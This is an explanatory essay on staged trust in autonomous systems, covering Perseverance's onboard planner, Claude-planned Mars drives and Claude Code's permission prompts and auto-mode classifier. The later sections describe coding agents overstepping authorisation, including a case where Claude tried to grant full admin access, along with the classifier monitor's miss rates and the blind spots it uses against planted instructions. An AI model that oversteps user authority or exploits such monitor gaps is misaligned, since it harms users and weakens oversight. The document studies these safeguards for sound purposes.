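The agent can now work freely on the development database, where mistakes matter less, but Replit's *Production Databases* states that it cannot modify the production one. Its structural changes can still reach production, because Replit applies them when the user publishes the application, including deleted columns and tables. If the agent has removed a column and the user publishes without noticing, the live data in that column is deleted too. Users can test the changes on a temporary copy before publishing, and can restore the production database to an earlier point afterward.

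## The Perseverance onboard planner: authority widened in stages

A strict limit on software is less of a drawback if people can relax it once they have evidence that the software can manage without it. JPL has done this with the Perseverance rover's onboard planner, which since October 2023 has decided when the rover carries out its activities. The planner searches for a workable schedule and contains no language model. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a separate trial, in which a language model planned drives in December 2025.

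For its first two and a half years on Mars, Perseverance worked as earlier rovers had, from a master sequence that fixed the time of every activity, nap and heating period. Planners could not predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so they assumed the worst and added a margin. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities took 28 percent less time than allotted on average. When an activity ended early, the rover stayed awake and idle until the next fixed start time. This wasted energy, because being awake uses more power than the rover's generator supplies.

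### What the planner decides

The ground team now sends a plan file instead of a master sequence. The file lists the day's activities, each with a priority, a period when it may run, and any other activities that must come first. It also sets limits on the battery's charge.

The planner schedules activities in order of priority. It gives each one a time that satisfies every constraint before moving on to the next. It never changes an earlier choice, even when doing so would produce a better schedule. Engineers accepted this because the planner shares a 133 MHz processor with the rest of the flight software, and they wanted each schedule within about 30 seconds.

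The engineers could also prove that the planner always finishes, because every part of the calculation has an upper limit. Partly for this reason, they used a lookup table in place of a routine that searched for a numerical solution (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*).

A second program, the plan controller, checks once a second whether the next activity can start. If the previous activity ended early and the motors are warm, the controller starts the next one ahead of schedule. If something is running late, the controller waits. If the wait is too long, it abandons that start time and the planner looks for another. The planner also makes a new schedule when an activity fails, when the rover wakes up, or when events have drifted far enough from the old schedule. On Mars, it does so about 16 times a day, with a range of 5 to 55.

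Heating is the hardest part of the onboard planner's job. The rover has to warm motors and some instruments before using them, which takes longer in the morning cold. Under the old method, human planners scheduled heating for the worst case, so the SHERLOC instrument, which looks for organic compounds, often worked at temperatures above its ideal. The onboard planner can start heating later if the rover is warmer than predicted. It also decides when the rover's computer sleeps.

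The ground team still decides what each activity does. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists the assurances the team gave the mission's scientists. The planner could move an activity, but the scientists would still choose its content and the period in which it could run.

These restrictions also made the plans easier to check. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the engineers first intended to simulate every way a day could unfold, but later settled for simulating the most likely one. Time windows and required orderings left few alternatives, and the team never wrote a plan that might have the rover drill on a day when everyone expected it to drive. For the remaining cases, the team relied on the flight software's own checks and on fault protection.

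### From the first tests to a whole day on Mars

JPL had considered onboard scheduling for Mars long before Perseverance. In 2007 engineers proposed putting CASPER, the planner from EO-1, on the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, but the mission did not approve it. Curiosity's designers also evaluated an onboard scheduler and left it out. Development of Perseverance's planner began in 2016, but the rover was still following fixed sequences when it landed in February 2021. The ground team's planning tool already used the same scheduling algorithms as the onboard planner, so planners could practise writing constraints in the meantime.

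Engineers began verifying the flight version in October 2021. They wrote 154 requirements and tested them in 32 groups. Reich and Chien (2025) judge in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* that EO-1's testing method would not have been enough for a rover, whose activities and surroundings are much less predictable than a satellite's. Most of the new tests therefore targeted a single capability.

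One group of tests, for example, looked at chains of activities in which something goes wrong. If each activity may start only when the one before it has finished, an activity that is never scheduled stops the next one from starting. The engineers confirmed that a looser condition, "finished or not scheduled", kept the activities in order without this problem. The driving team planned to use such conditions.

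The engineers also converted plans that Perseverance had already carried out so the planner could use them. They had hundreds of days of these plans, with records of how long each activity took, how warm the hardware was and how much charge remained. This data let them drop a formal campaign of randomised simulations, which Reich and Chien say would have been critical if the planner had been in charge from landing.

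The tests for the first release found 57 anomalies. The engineers fixed some in the software and worked around others, for example with a new flight rule. Several of the most serious anomalies involved heating.

Engineers ran most tests of the planner in software, then moved to the real flight computer and finally to a nearly identical rover on Earth. In July 2022 this twin carried out a plan that used cameras and other instruments on its mast. A longer test in November covered a complete cycle, in which the ground team made a plan, the twin executed it, and the team assessed the results and planned again. The plan included the twin's first drive under the planner's control.

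Trials on Mars followed between May and July 2023, as three "first-time activities" like those the team had used for the rover's self-driving functions:

1. The planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes, using dummy activities that moved no hardware. It started activities early and late, cut off ones that ran too long, and then handed back control.
2. The planner also managed radio contacts, sleep, waking and heating, again with dummy activities.
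3. The planner ran the rover for a whole Martian day, with real engineering and science activities.

The first trial included switching the planner off, so the team had tested how to stop it before it controlled anything that could break. The planner next took control of sleep and heating. A mistake at this stage could drain the battery or leave a motor cold, but no motor was due to move yet.

Engineers had written the plans for these trials well ahead, so the trials tested the software more than the daily routine. A readiness test from 2 to 14 August 2023 covered the routine. Operators used the real schedule, staffing and tools to plan for the rover's twin on Earth, partly on their days off, and started each day from the results of the previous day's run. They met every objective except keeping heating going from one plan into the next, which worked only partially.

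The planner took over regular operations on 5 October 2023. By then, more than 150 people had attended a seven-session "flight school" on the new system. For about the first six months, each planning shift had an additional specialist who knew how the planner behaved.

### Two modes, and features that stayed off

JPL released the planner in two modes. In the first, activities could start earlier or later and take more or less time, but their order stayed the same. Waldram compares this mode to an accordion. The second mode let the planner reorder activities and add optional ones.

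| Decision | Master sequence | First mode | Second mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an activity does | Ground team | Ground team | Ground team |
| When it starts | Ground team | Planner, within limits | Planner, within limits |
| Heating, sleep and waking | Ground team | Planner | Planner |
| Order of activities | Ground team | Ground team | Planner, within limits |
| Whether optional activities run | Not available | Not available | Planner |

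The first mode's restrictions wasted some of the energy the planner saved. The planner saved energy by letting the rover sleep earlier, but the battery could not store all of it. Parjan and Gaines report that at first the rover had to discard about 20 percent of the savings. Using that energy on the same day required extra activities, which the first mode did not allow. Once operators were used to writing constraints and had seen the savings, lifting the restrictions became the project's main priority apart from urgent fixes. The last of the capabilities the mission wanted came into use by May 2024.

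An optional activity runs only if the rover has time and energy to spare. This suits atmospheric observations, since scientists want many of them but don't need every one. The planner once ran a recording of dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at what turned out to be a better time to see them. Drives also benefited, because the rover can now start driving as soon as earlier work is done and its motors are warm, and continue until a fixed time of day. A command in the drive's own sequence can stop it sooner if the battery runs too low.

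Staged authority can stop before the software uses everything it can do. Several finished features of the planner were never used. It could have lengthened activities to fill spare time, aimed for a preferred start time within the allowed period, or accounted for how much data each activity would produce. In early 2024 Parjan and Gaines still expected the second mode to include longer activities. The team decided that the benefit did not justify the testing, new procedures and trials on the twin that each feature would need.

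### The record since October 2023

The planner had carried out 257 plans covering 429 Martian days by 29 January 2025, and 384 plans covering 656 days by 25 September 2025. Chien (2026), in a later talk with the same title as the first, gives totals for December 2025 of over 400 plans and 700 days, with more than 20 kilometres of driving. Hazelrig and colleagues recall hearing that the planner would never be used to collect rock samples because this was supposedly too complex and risky. The rover collected one under the planner's control a week after the switch.

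Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports related to the new system, out of 159 that the mission filed between October 2023 and early 2025. His count includes problems with anything that had changed in daily operations. The ground team caught far more of these problems before sending a plan than occurred on Mars. Six reports concerned activities that failed. Waldram attributes three and a half of these to heating data that the ground team prepared, which still needed error-prone manual review, one and a half to the planner's own software, and one to a ground procedure. (The halves reflect a failure with more than one cause.)

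None of these anomalies forced the mission to return to the old method. The record is good, but 384 plans are too few to rule out a rare disaster. If every plan carried the same independent risk of a failure serious enough to force a return, a risk as high as about one in 130 per plan would still be consistent with this record at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The rover is worth billions of dollars, so most of the case for safety has to come from the tests, the limits on what the planner may decide, and the fault protection underneath it.

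The planner also created new difficulties for its operators. The mission still used three power models that gave conflicting results. Engineers had built heating workarounds that operators could not see, so the rover sometimes seemed to behave impossibly. Hazelrig and colleagues warn that such failures shake the confidence of experienced operators, who cannot recognise or correct them as easily as a simple command error. In their view, operators tolerate this only because the benefits are large.

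Estimates of those benefits vary. In Chien's informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, 96 percent of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 percent to the activities the team had scheduled directly. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports a significant fall in idle time. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s productivity* (Aerospace America, 2026) cites a paper's finding that the planner raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10 percent.

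Any such percentage depends on the comparison behind it. No second rover worked the same terrain under the old method, and Perseverance's tasks changed as it climbed out of its crater. Engineers can instead simulate the comparison. During verification, for example, they took the plans from a long drive in 2022 and modelled how much farther the rover would have gone with the planner in control. This holds the terrain constant but relies on the simulator being accurate. The count of optional activities uses real events, but it omits the effect Chien considers more valuable, which is that the rover needs fewer days set aside for recharging and so finishes its main work sooner.

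### The limit on tilt

JPL has also relaxed limits on the separate software that steers Perseverance around obstacles. When the rover landed, this software could not choose a route that tilted it by more than 16 degrees. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues) traces the limit to tests on Earth with Scarecrow, a test version of Curiosity, in pure sand. Sand dunes were the worst case, and most of the ground in Jezero Crater was firmer.

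The tilt limit hardly mattered for three years, because nearly all of the crater floor was flat enough. Then, from 20 March to 24 May 2024, the rover entered steeper and rockier terrain and could not drive itself at all. JPL formed a group to adapt the software. The group raised the limit after Monte Carlo studies, which simulate a task many times with randomly varied conditions, showed that the change would not harm overall performance. Later that year Perseverance became the first Mars rover to attempt slopes of more than 20 degrees while steering itself.

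Tilt is only a rough guide to the real danger, that the wheels may slip and dig in. In September 2024 the rover began climbing a hill of 15 to 20 degrees that looked easy, but the soil gave the wheels very little grip. Many drives stopped automatically because the wheels slipped too much, even though planners had raised the slip limit as well as the tilt limit. The planners then tried driving backwards and across the slope until the rover reached rockier ground and could climb. Relaxing the tilt limit was reasonable partly because a second check measured slip directly.

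On another drive, the team relaxed a check for one day. Perseverance measures its progress by tracking features in images of the ground, and normally stops if this fails repeatedly. In late 2024, two drives stopped early because the ground had no features the software could track. For the next drive, on 3 December, planners switched off the usual response and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover is designed to be able to free itself after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. The ground there had also proved firm. The measurements failed for the first 26 metres, then recovered when the rover reached more varied ground.

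The new driving software of August 2025 contained 14 changes, and JPL would normally have tried them all on the twin first. But engineers had removed some of the twin's wheel motors to find out how long such motors last. The twin could drive again from March 2025, with its middle wheels rolling freely, but that left too little time to test everything.

JPL postponed the review by six weeks. The team finished testing the changes that it could not switch off, and sent the other new features to Mars disabled, to stay that way until their tests were complete. The rover began using the software on 8 August, and Maimone and colleagues report that some testing was still under way months later. The robotics team had lost 25 people in little over a year, which contributed to the delay. The arrangement let the mission keep its date for the update without giving the rover untested authority. Maimone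 and colleagues call it unusual but reasonable.

### What the stages relied on

The planner's engineers knew a lot about the job before the planner took it over. They had Perseverance's plans and telemetry from Jezero crater, and operators who had run the rover every day since landing. When a test disagreed with past experience, someone could usually find out why. Local records also mattered for the tilt limit, which the team could improve only after learning what driving in Jezero was like.

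All this evidence also concerned one vehicle, so if a heater warmed up slowly in one trial, engineers could allow for it in the next. One ground team read every anomaly report and controlled every increase in authority, so a problem that appeared one day could change the next day's plan.

The software also changed slowly. By March 2025 nobody was still developing the planner. When an earlier release changed parts of it, engineers repeated a large share of the previous tests. The August 2025 update replaced only the driving component of the flight software. Perseverance has received two small patches between full updates, about one every 30 months, while Curiosity received 13 in its first ten years. A mission can therefore apply what it learned in one month to the same program in the next. Users who widen a coding agent's authority as they come to trust it may not be using the same program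 from month to month.

Finally, the team could go back, and it wrote down in advance what would make it do so. It would accept a ten-hour planning shift on the first day, but would reassess if plans for single days kept taking eight hours or more. A gap in the simulator's ability to check commands would be another reason. Heating worried the team most, and a return was likely "if thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly".

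To keep both methods available, the designers built one planning tool for both and allowed very few features that worked only with the old method. They also wanted the onboard planner to handle every ordinary kind of day before the switch, because operators would otherwise have had to change methods repeatedly, with two sets of procedures and more chances to send a wrong command. Operators still use the old method in safe mode and during software updates, and they used it when the Sun came between Earth and Mars in November 2023, so they have had reason to stay in practice.

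## A language model plans a rover drive: Perseverance in December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres on the rim of Jezero Crater, following routes planned by Anthropic's language model Claude. JPL calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world. The rover's onboard planner already decided when a drive would start, but until then people had chosen where the rover went.

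Human planners study images and terrain data, then mark out a route with waypoints, locations where the rover starts a new set of instructions. They usually space these no more than 100 metres apart. Between waypoints, the rover's self-driving software steers around obstacles, but it has only the rover's view of the ground and can't plan far ahead. A route around a large field of sand therefore has to be planned on Earth. A bad route can end a mission. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

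### How Claude drew the route

JPL's engineers ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for using Claude as a coding agent. According to Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet*, the engineers first had to give the model data and experience from their years of driving the rover, because a single prompt was not enough.

Claude planned the route using overhead images from HiRISE, a camera on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, and slope data from digital elevation models, which record the height of the ground at each point. Claude identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path with waypoints.

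Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, then critiqued the draft and revised the waypoints. A model can catch some of its mistakes this way, but it reviews the draft using the same images and has the same weaknesses as before. If Claude had mistaken a patch of sand for rock, it could easily have repeated the error on a second look. EO-1's engineers had a similar problem with checks that a program generated from the planner's own model.

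Finally, Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which dates from the Spirit and Opportunity mission and is based on XML, a text format that labels each piece of data. The engineers could then run the commands through a simulation that the mission already used daily.

### Simulation and review

JPL calls this simulator a digital twin. It is a software model, separate from the physical copy of the rover that engineers had used to test the onboard planner. The engineers used the digital twin to verify over 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars.

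JPL and Anthropic describe different purposes for the simulation, though one simulated drive can serve both. JPL wanted to confirm that the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic writes that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. The number of variables indicates how much of the rover's state the simulator tracks, but not how well it represents the ground. If planners misjudge the soil, as they did on the slippery hill in September 2024, the simulation can contain the same error.

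JPL's engineers also reviewed the plans and found that they needed only minor changes. In one example Anthropic gives, the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Claude had only overhead images, while the human planners also had ground-level images from the rover's cameras, which showed the ripples more clearly. The planners split the route more precisely there than Claude had.

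Overhead images are coarse by comparison. Maimone and colleagues report that each pixel covers a square 50 centimetres wide in a HiRISE map that the mission sent to the rover that same month. Reviewers who had only such images might have approved the corridor as Claude drew it. The people who corrected it knew how to drive the rover and had information that Claude lacked.

People contributed more to these drives than JPL's announcement suggests. Its summary describes a route made "without the input of human route planners". But NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, the caption to an annotated image of the 10 December drive, explains that the mission's drivers set the first stretch themselves, using pictures the rover had taken of the surface ahead. The announcement also describes Claude as using the same imagery and data as human planners, which does not fit Anthropic's account of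 the corridor.

### On Mars

The second drive lasted two and a half hours, and signals from Earth took about twenty minutes to arrive. Throughout the drive, the self-driving software photographed the ground, mapped its height, and compared possible paths to the next waypoint. NASA says the software could choose only paths inside "keep-in zones", areas marked out in advance.

Claude's waypoints set the general course, and older software chose the exact path. By 11 December, that software had steered Perseverance for nearly 32 kilometres in its standard mode, which avoids detected obstacles and any areas planners have ruled out. It could also respond to rocks too small to see from orbit. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes how planners can replay the options the rover considered during a drive and see why it chose one path over another.

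### Why an unpredictable planner was acceptable

If the engineers had run Claude twice on the same images, they might have got two different routes, and they could not have predicted either one exactly. This mattered little because all the unpredictability came before the checks. Once Claude had written its commands, they changed only if a person edited them, so the engineers could simulate the whole drive, argue about it and correct it before sending the commands.

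Approving an AI agent's plan is not the same as approving its actions, because the agent can depart from the plan. For reviewers to check the commands themselves, as they can with a rover, developers would have to make the agent write all its commands before running any of them. That is possible for tasks such as changing a database's structure, but impractical for finding out why a website is slow.

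Claude also had no authority over the rover. It could propose a route, but the engineers decided what to send. A useless draft would have wasted some of their working time. This protected only the rover. Claude Code can edit files and run commands on the computer where it is installed, so JPL still had ordinary reasons to limit what it could access on the ground.

The output format also helped. A file of rover commands can contain a bad route, but it can't do the many other things a shell script can, and an engineer can read all of it. However, the command language doesn't show whether a route is safe, because the commands for a path into soft sand look as correct as those for a path over bedrock.

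The engineers checked the plan using the simulator and their own judgement, as they did for drives they had planned themselves, so JPL did not have to invent a test for plans written by a language model. Because the rover receives commands only about once a day, several people had time to examine the 246-metre drive before it happened.

These conditions support one another. A simulator is of little use if the software can act before anyone runs the simulation, and reviewers under heavy time pressure may miss a few ripples in a photograph. An organisation that only had a person approve the model's output would copy the most visible part of JPL's safeguard but leave out much of the rest.

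### What two drives can establish

The drives showed that Claude could draft a route good enough for planners to correct and use. They covered 456 metres in total, about one percent of the distance Perseverance had driven by then.

Two successful drives provide almost no information about how often such routes would fail. A method that failed on three drives out of four would still succeed twice in a row about one time in 16. Nobody believes that Claude's routes were that bad, but the evidence that they were better comes almost entirely from the simulation and the review rather than the drives on Mars.

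The rover also drove the corrected plans, so its success is evidence about Claude, the simulator, the reviewers and the self-driving software together. It can't show whether the original path between the ripples would have been safe. Researchers could learn more about Claude's own contribution by having it plan hundreds of drives that the rover has already made and asking planners to mark the errors without knowing who drew each route. Those drives would also come with records of where the wheels had slipped.

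Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports a comparison of this kind, or how many drafts the engineers discarded. The phrase "minor changes" comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and a small edit can prevent a serious accident. Both organisations had reason to present the trial as a success. Neither names the version of Claude, so it is hard to tell how far the result applies to later models.

### The cost of expert review

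JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time they spend planning routes. Anthropic reports this estimate without supporting measurements. The company also expects more consistent drives and less time spent on training, which would let operators plan more drives and analyse more data.

The estimate covers planning, but someone still has to review the plan. Reviewing Claude's draft alone can be quick, but comparing it with ground-level images, as the planners did at the corridor, repeats part of the work that the draft was meant to save. More thorough review therefore reduces the saving, and a busy team could be tempted to review less after a trial that needed only minor corrections.

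The team was already short of people. Maimone and colleagues report that the robotic operations team, which includes the rover planners, lost 25 people, or 53.2 percent of the team, between September 2024 and December 2025. Because of budget cuts, the mission replaced only ten of them.

| Reason for leaving | People |
|---|---|
| Job at another company | 7 |
| Layoffs at JPL | 5 |
| Another role at JPL | 4 |
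| Change in the policy on remote work | 4 |
| Budget cuts | 4 |
| Return to university | 1 |

The team also runs the robotic arm and the sampling equipment, and several of those who left had led that work, so the mission probably lost well under 25 drive planners. Still, by the time of the Claude trial, it had far fewer experts on what the rover could safely do.

In January 2025, wildfires near JPL stopped the mission's operations for twelve days. When work resumed, 17.6 percent of the team still could not return to their homes, and it took months before they could work their usual number of planning shifts. Their colleagues took on extra shifts. The rover kept getting its commands, but the experts who checked them had less time for other tasks, which significantly slowed some of the team's longer-term work.

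Staff shortages make a tool like Claude more attractive but also weaken the review that makes it safe to use. Vandi Verma, a roboticist at JPL, hopes such tools will let rovers drive kilometres at a time with minimal work for operators. Longer drives would give each reviewer more ground to examine. Today's reviewers know what a dangerous ripple looks like partly because they have planned so many drives. If Claude drafts most routes and new planners train for less time, the next generation may also be worse at finding Claude's mistakes. Two drives were too few for any such effect to appear. JPL could guard against it by having planners continue to draw some routes by hand.

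### Use since December 2025

JPL meant the trial to lead to regular use. At an event presenting its Rover Operations Center, which had led the trial, JPL showed how the software could help rover planners with future routes. But JPL does not appear to have announced another drive planned by Claude. In October 2026, *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (JPL, 2026) described the rover as navigating between waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth".

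Politics may be part of the reason. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a public clash with the company over AI safeguards (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety dispute*). Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed the Mars drive among the government uses affected. NASA then indicated to the news site FedScoop that it had stopped using Anthropic's products or planned to stop. A judge later barred the administration from enforcing rules meant to cut the company off from the federal government (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). It is unclear whether the rover team has gone back to Claude since then.

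Researchers at Stanford University and NASA's Ames Research Center have since tried giving a language model a smaller role. Their simulated rover is based on VIPER, a NASA rover designed to look for ice near the Moon's south pole. A conventional search program plans the route. The language model explains the result to scientists and can rerun the program under conditions they choose, but it can't override the plan. In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) expect people to trust a model more in this role because it does not directly influence the planner's decisions.

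A model that explains a route without drawing it can still influence the people who approve the plan. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the assistant, 90.9 percent of responses were faithful to the planner's output, up from 26.7 percent when the model had no tools or mission documents. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the assistant, the figure was 65.3 percent. In each case the other company's model graded the responses, so some of the difference between the two assistants may come from the graders. A scientist who relied on an unfaithful explanation could approve a route for a false reason.

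## Coding agents: permission prompts and authority that grows with use

Claude Code, the software JPL's engineers used to plan the two rover drives, usually runs on a programmer's own computer, where its commands take effect within seconds. Until August 2026, by default it asked the user before running a command or changing a file. This permission prompt is the coding agent's version of sign-off.

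### How a coding agent asks for approval

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The model outputs a tool call containing a shell command, and the surrounding software checks the command against the user's permission settings. If no setting covers the command, the software displays it and waits for the user to approve it, refuse it, or choose not to be asked again. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching for text, go ahead without a prompt.

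Users can also write "allow-rules" that let certain commands run without a prompt. A rule for a tool that only formats code gives the agent little extra power, while one for `python` gives it almost as much power as a full shell.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules for `python` or similar programs. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. Anthropic does not give the number of users or sessions behind these figures.

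### What users approve

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent. Anthropic doesn't give the sample or time period for either figure, so the difference may not reflect a real change.

Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A high approval rate therefore does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic suspects approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. To test for it, researchers need to know which commands were dangerous.

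Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate is.

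The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they were not working on their own projects. A programmer whose company's database was at stake might do better. But a programmer also sees far more prompts than a tester does in one session, and the decline within sessions suggests that seeing more prompts would make performance worse.

### The time that review takes

Even a reviewer who never got tired would run out of time. If an agent takes 1,000 actions on a large task and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each one, the reviews take about 8.3 hours. Without them, an agent that needs five seconds per action could finish the task in under an hour and a half.

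Preparing one Perseverance plan takes an average of 6.5 hours, according to Waldram. The rover carried out 7,810 activities in its first 257 plans under the onboard planner, or about 30 per plan. That works out to roughly 13 minutes of preparation per activity, with several specialists taking part. A rover activity is much larger than a typical tool call. But the 6.5 hours cover all the activities for an average of 1.7 Martian days, and the rover has other work to do while the team prepares the next plan, whereas the agent in the example has to stop 1,000 times.

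Satellite operators reached a similar limit as the number of satellites grew. In September 2019 the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite out of the path of a satellite in SpaceX's Starlink internet network, after days of analysis and an exchange of emails. ESA (2019) warned that this manual process would become impossible as traffic increased. The Space Review reported that it had already partly failed, because a bug in SpaceX's paging system had kept its operator from seeing that the risk had risen. SpaceX now lets software decide whether to manoeuvre, although DLR's *Collision avoidance* notes that many organisations still keep analysts on call for this decision. Starlink satellites move when the calculated chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the industry standard is 1 in 10,000. SpaceX (2026) reported 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May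 2026, an average of one every 76 seconds. In late 2025, according to SpaceX's *Stargaze*, another operator's satellite changed course five hours before it was due to pass a Starlink satellite, which cut the expected distance between them from about 9,000 metres to 60. The Starlink satellite reacted within an hour, and SpaceX believes it might not have done so if a human had needed to approve the move. However, the software's task is much narrower than a coding agent's, because it mostly compares one calculated risk with a fixed threshold and has one kind of response.

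### A classifier in place of most prompts

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for Claude Code's individual and team subscribers that August. In auto mode, a second language model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic calls this model a classifier because it sorts actions into ones to allow and ones to block.

The software still lets the agent read and search without going through the classifier. The agent can also edit files inside the project this way, because version control records each change and the programmer can review it later. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Auto mode ignores broad allow-rules, such as the one for `python`, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

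The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent's claim that a deletion is safe cannot influence its decision. It also does not receive the results of the tool calls, which keeps out instructions a stranger has planted in a web page. But the classifier therefore has less information. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

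Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts from other sources. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software identifies for the classifier which changes the programmer has not yet committed to version control. EO-1's executive similarly used telemetry to check the satellite's state before sending a command.

The review has two stages. In the first, the classifier answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, it considers the same information again in the second stage, reasoning step by step, and may then allow the action. Its instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or switching off logging. It is also instructed to treat anything the user did not ask for as unauthorised.

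In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account, and the classifier blocked it. A fixed rule banning that role would also have blocked an administrator who wanted to assign it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present.

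### The classifier's two kinds of error

A classifier can block a harmless action or allow a dangerous one. Anthropic measured both errors in the spring, when the classifier ran on its Sonnet 4.6 model.

| Test set | Number of actions | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
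| Real "overeager" actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the model tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In the illustrative task of 1,000 actions, the full classifier would block about four harmless ones. The agent would usually have to try again after each block, but this wouldn't take up the user's time. The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but also lets through more of the dangerous actions.

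The 17 percent figure is uncertain because it rests on about nine misses in a sample of 52. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it excludes any dangerous action that went unnoticed. EO-1's engineers had the same problem with missing constraints.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. The request is related to that action but does not authorise it. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

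The classifier did much better than people in the August study, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 percent). These commands were clearly dangerous, so the result does not show that the classifier had improved on the 52 ambiguous actions from the spring. Anthropic's August publication gives no new result for those.

The study also shows that a tired reviewer would add little as a second check. Of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, the testers had refused only six. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers missed nearly everything the classifier missed, whereas different layers on EO-1 could catch different failures.

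Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety system had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm, meaning harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, occurred without the user explicitly asking for it in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Anthropic does not state how many sessions it graded, and it did not assign users to the two modes at random. People who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

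Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. In the spring it wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully. The study suggests that few people keep up such careful review for long.

### Authority from habit and authority from tests

Users also give Claude Code more authority as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers all interactive sessions by users who joined after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 percent.

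Growing trust may not explain all of this increase. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within five months was an unusually heavy user and may have wanted fewer prompts from the start. Anthropic adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change their settings.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with about 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

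The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this view. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In another 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing damage is not among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented it. An interruption can also come too late, because a command that deletes a table finishes in moments. And some users are barely watching. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open at once and checks on them when necessary.

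JPL expanded the authority of Perseverance's onboard planner based on tests it could have failed. A user who clicks "don't ask again" after approving twenty harmless commands hasn't run such a test. The user has learned that the agent often does harmless things, but little about what it will do when a login fails and it finds someone else's password in a file.

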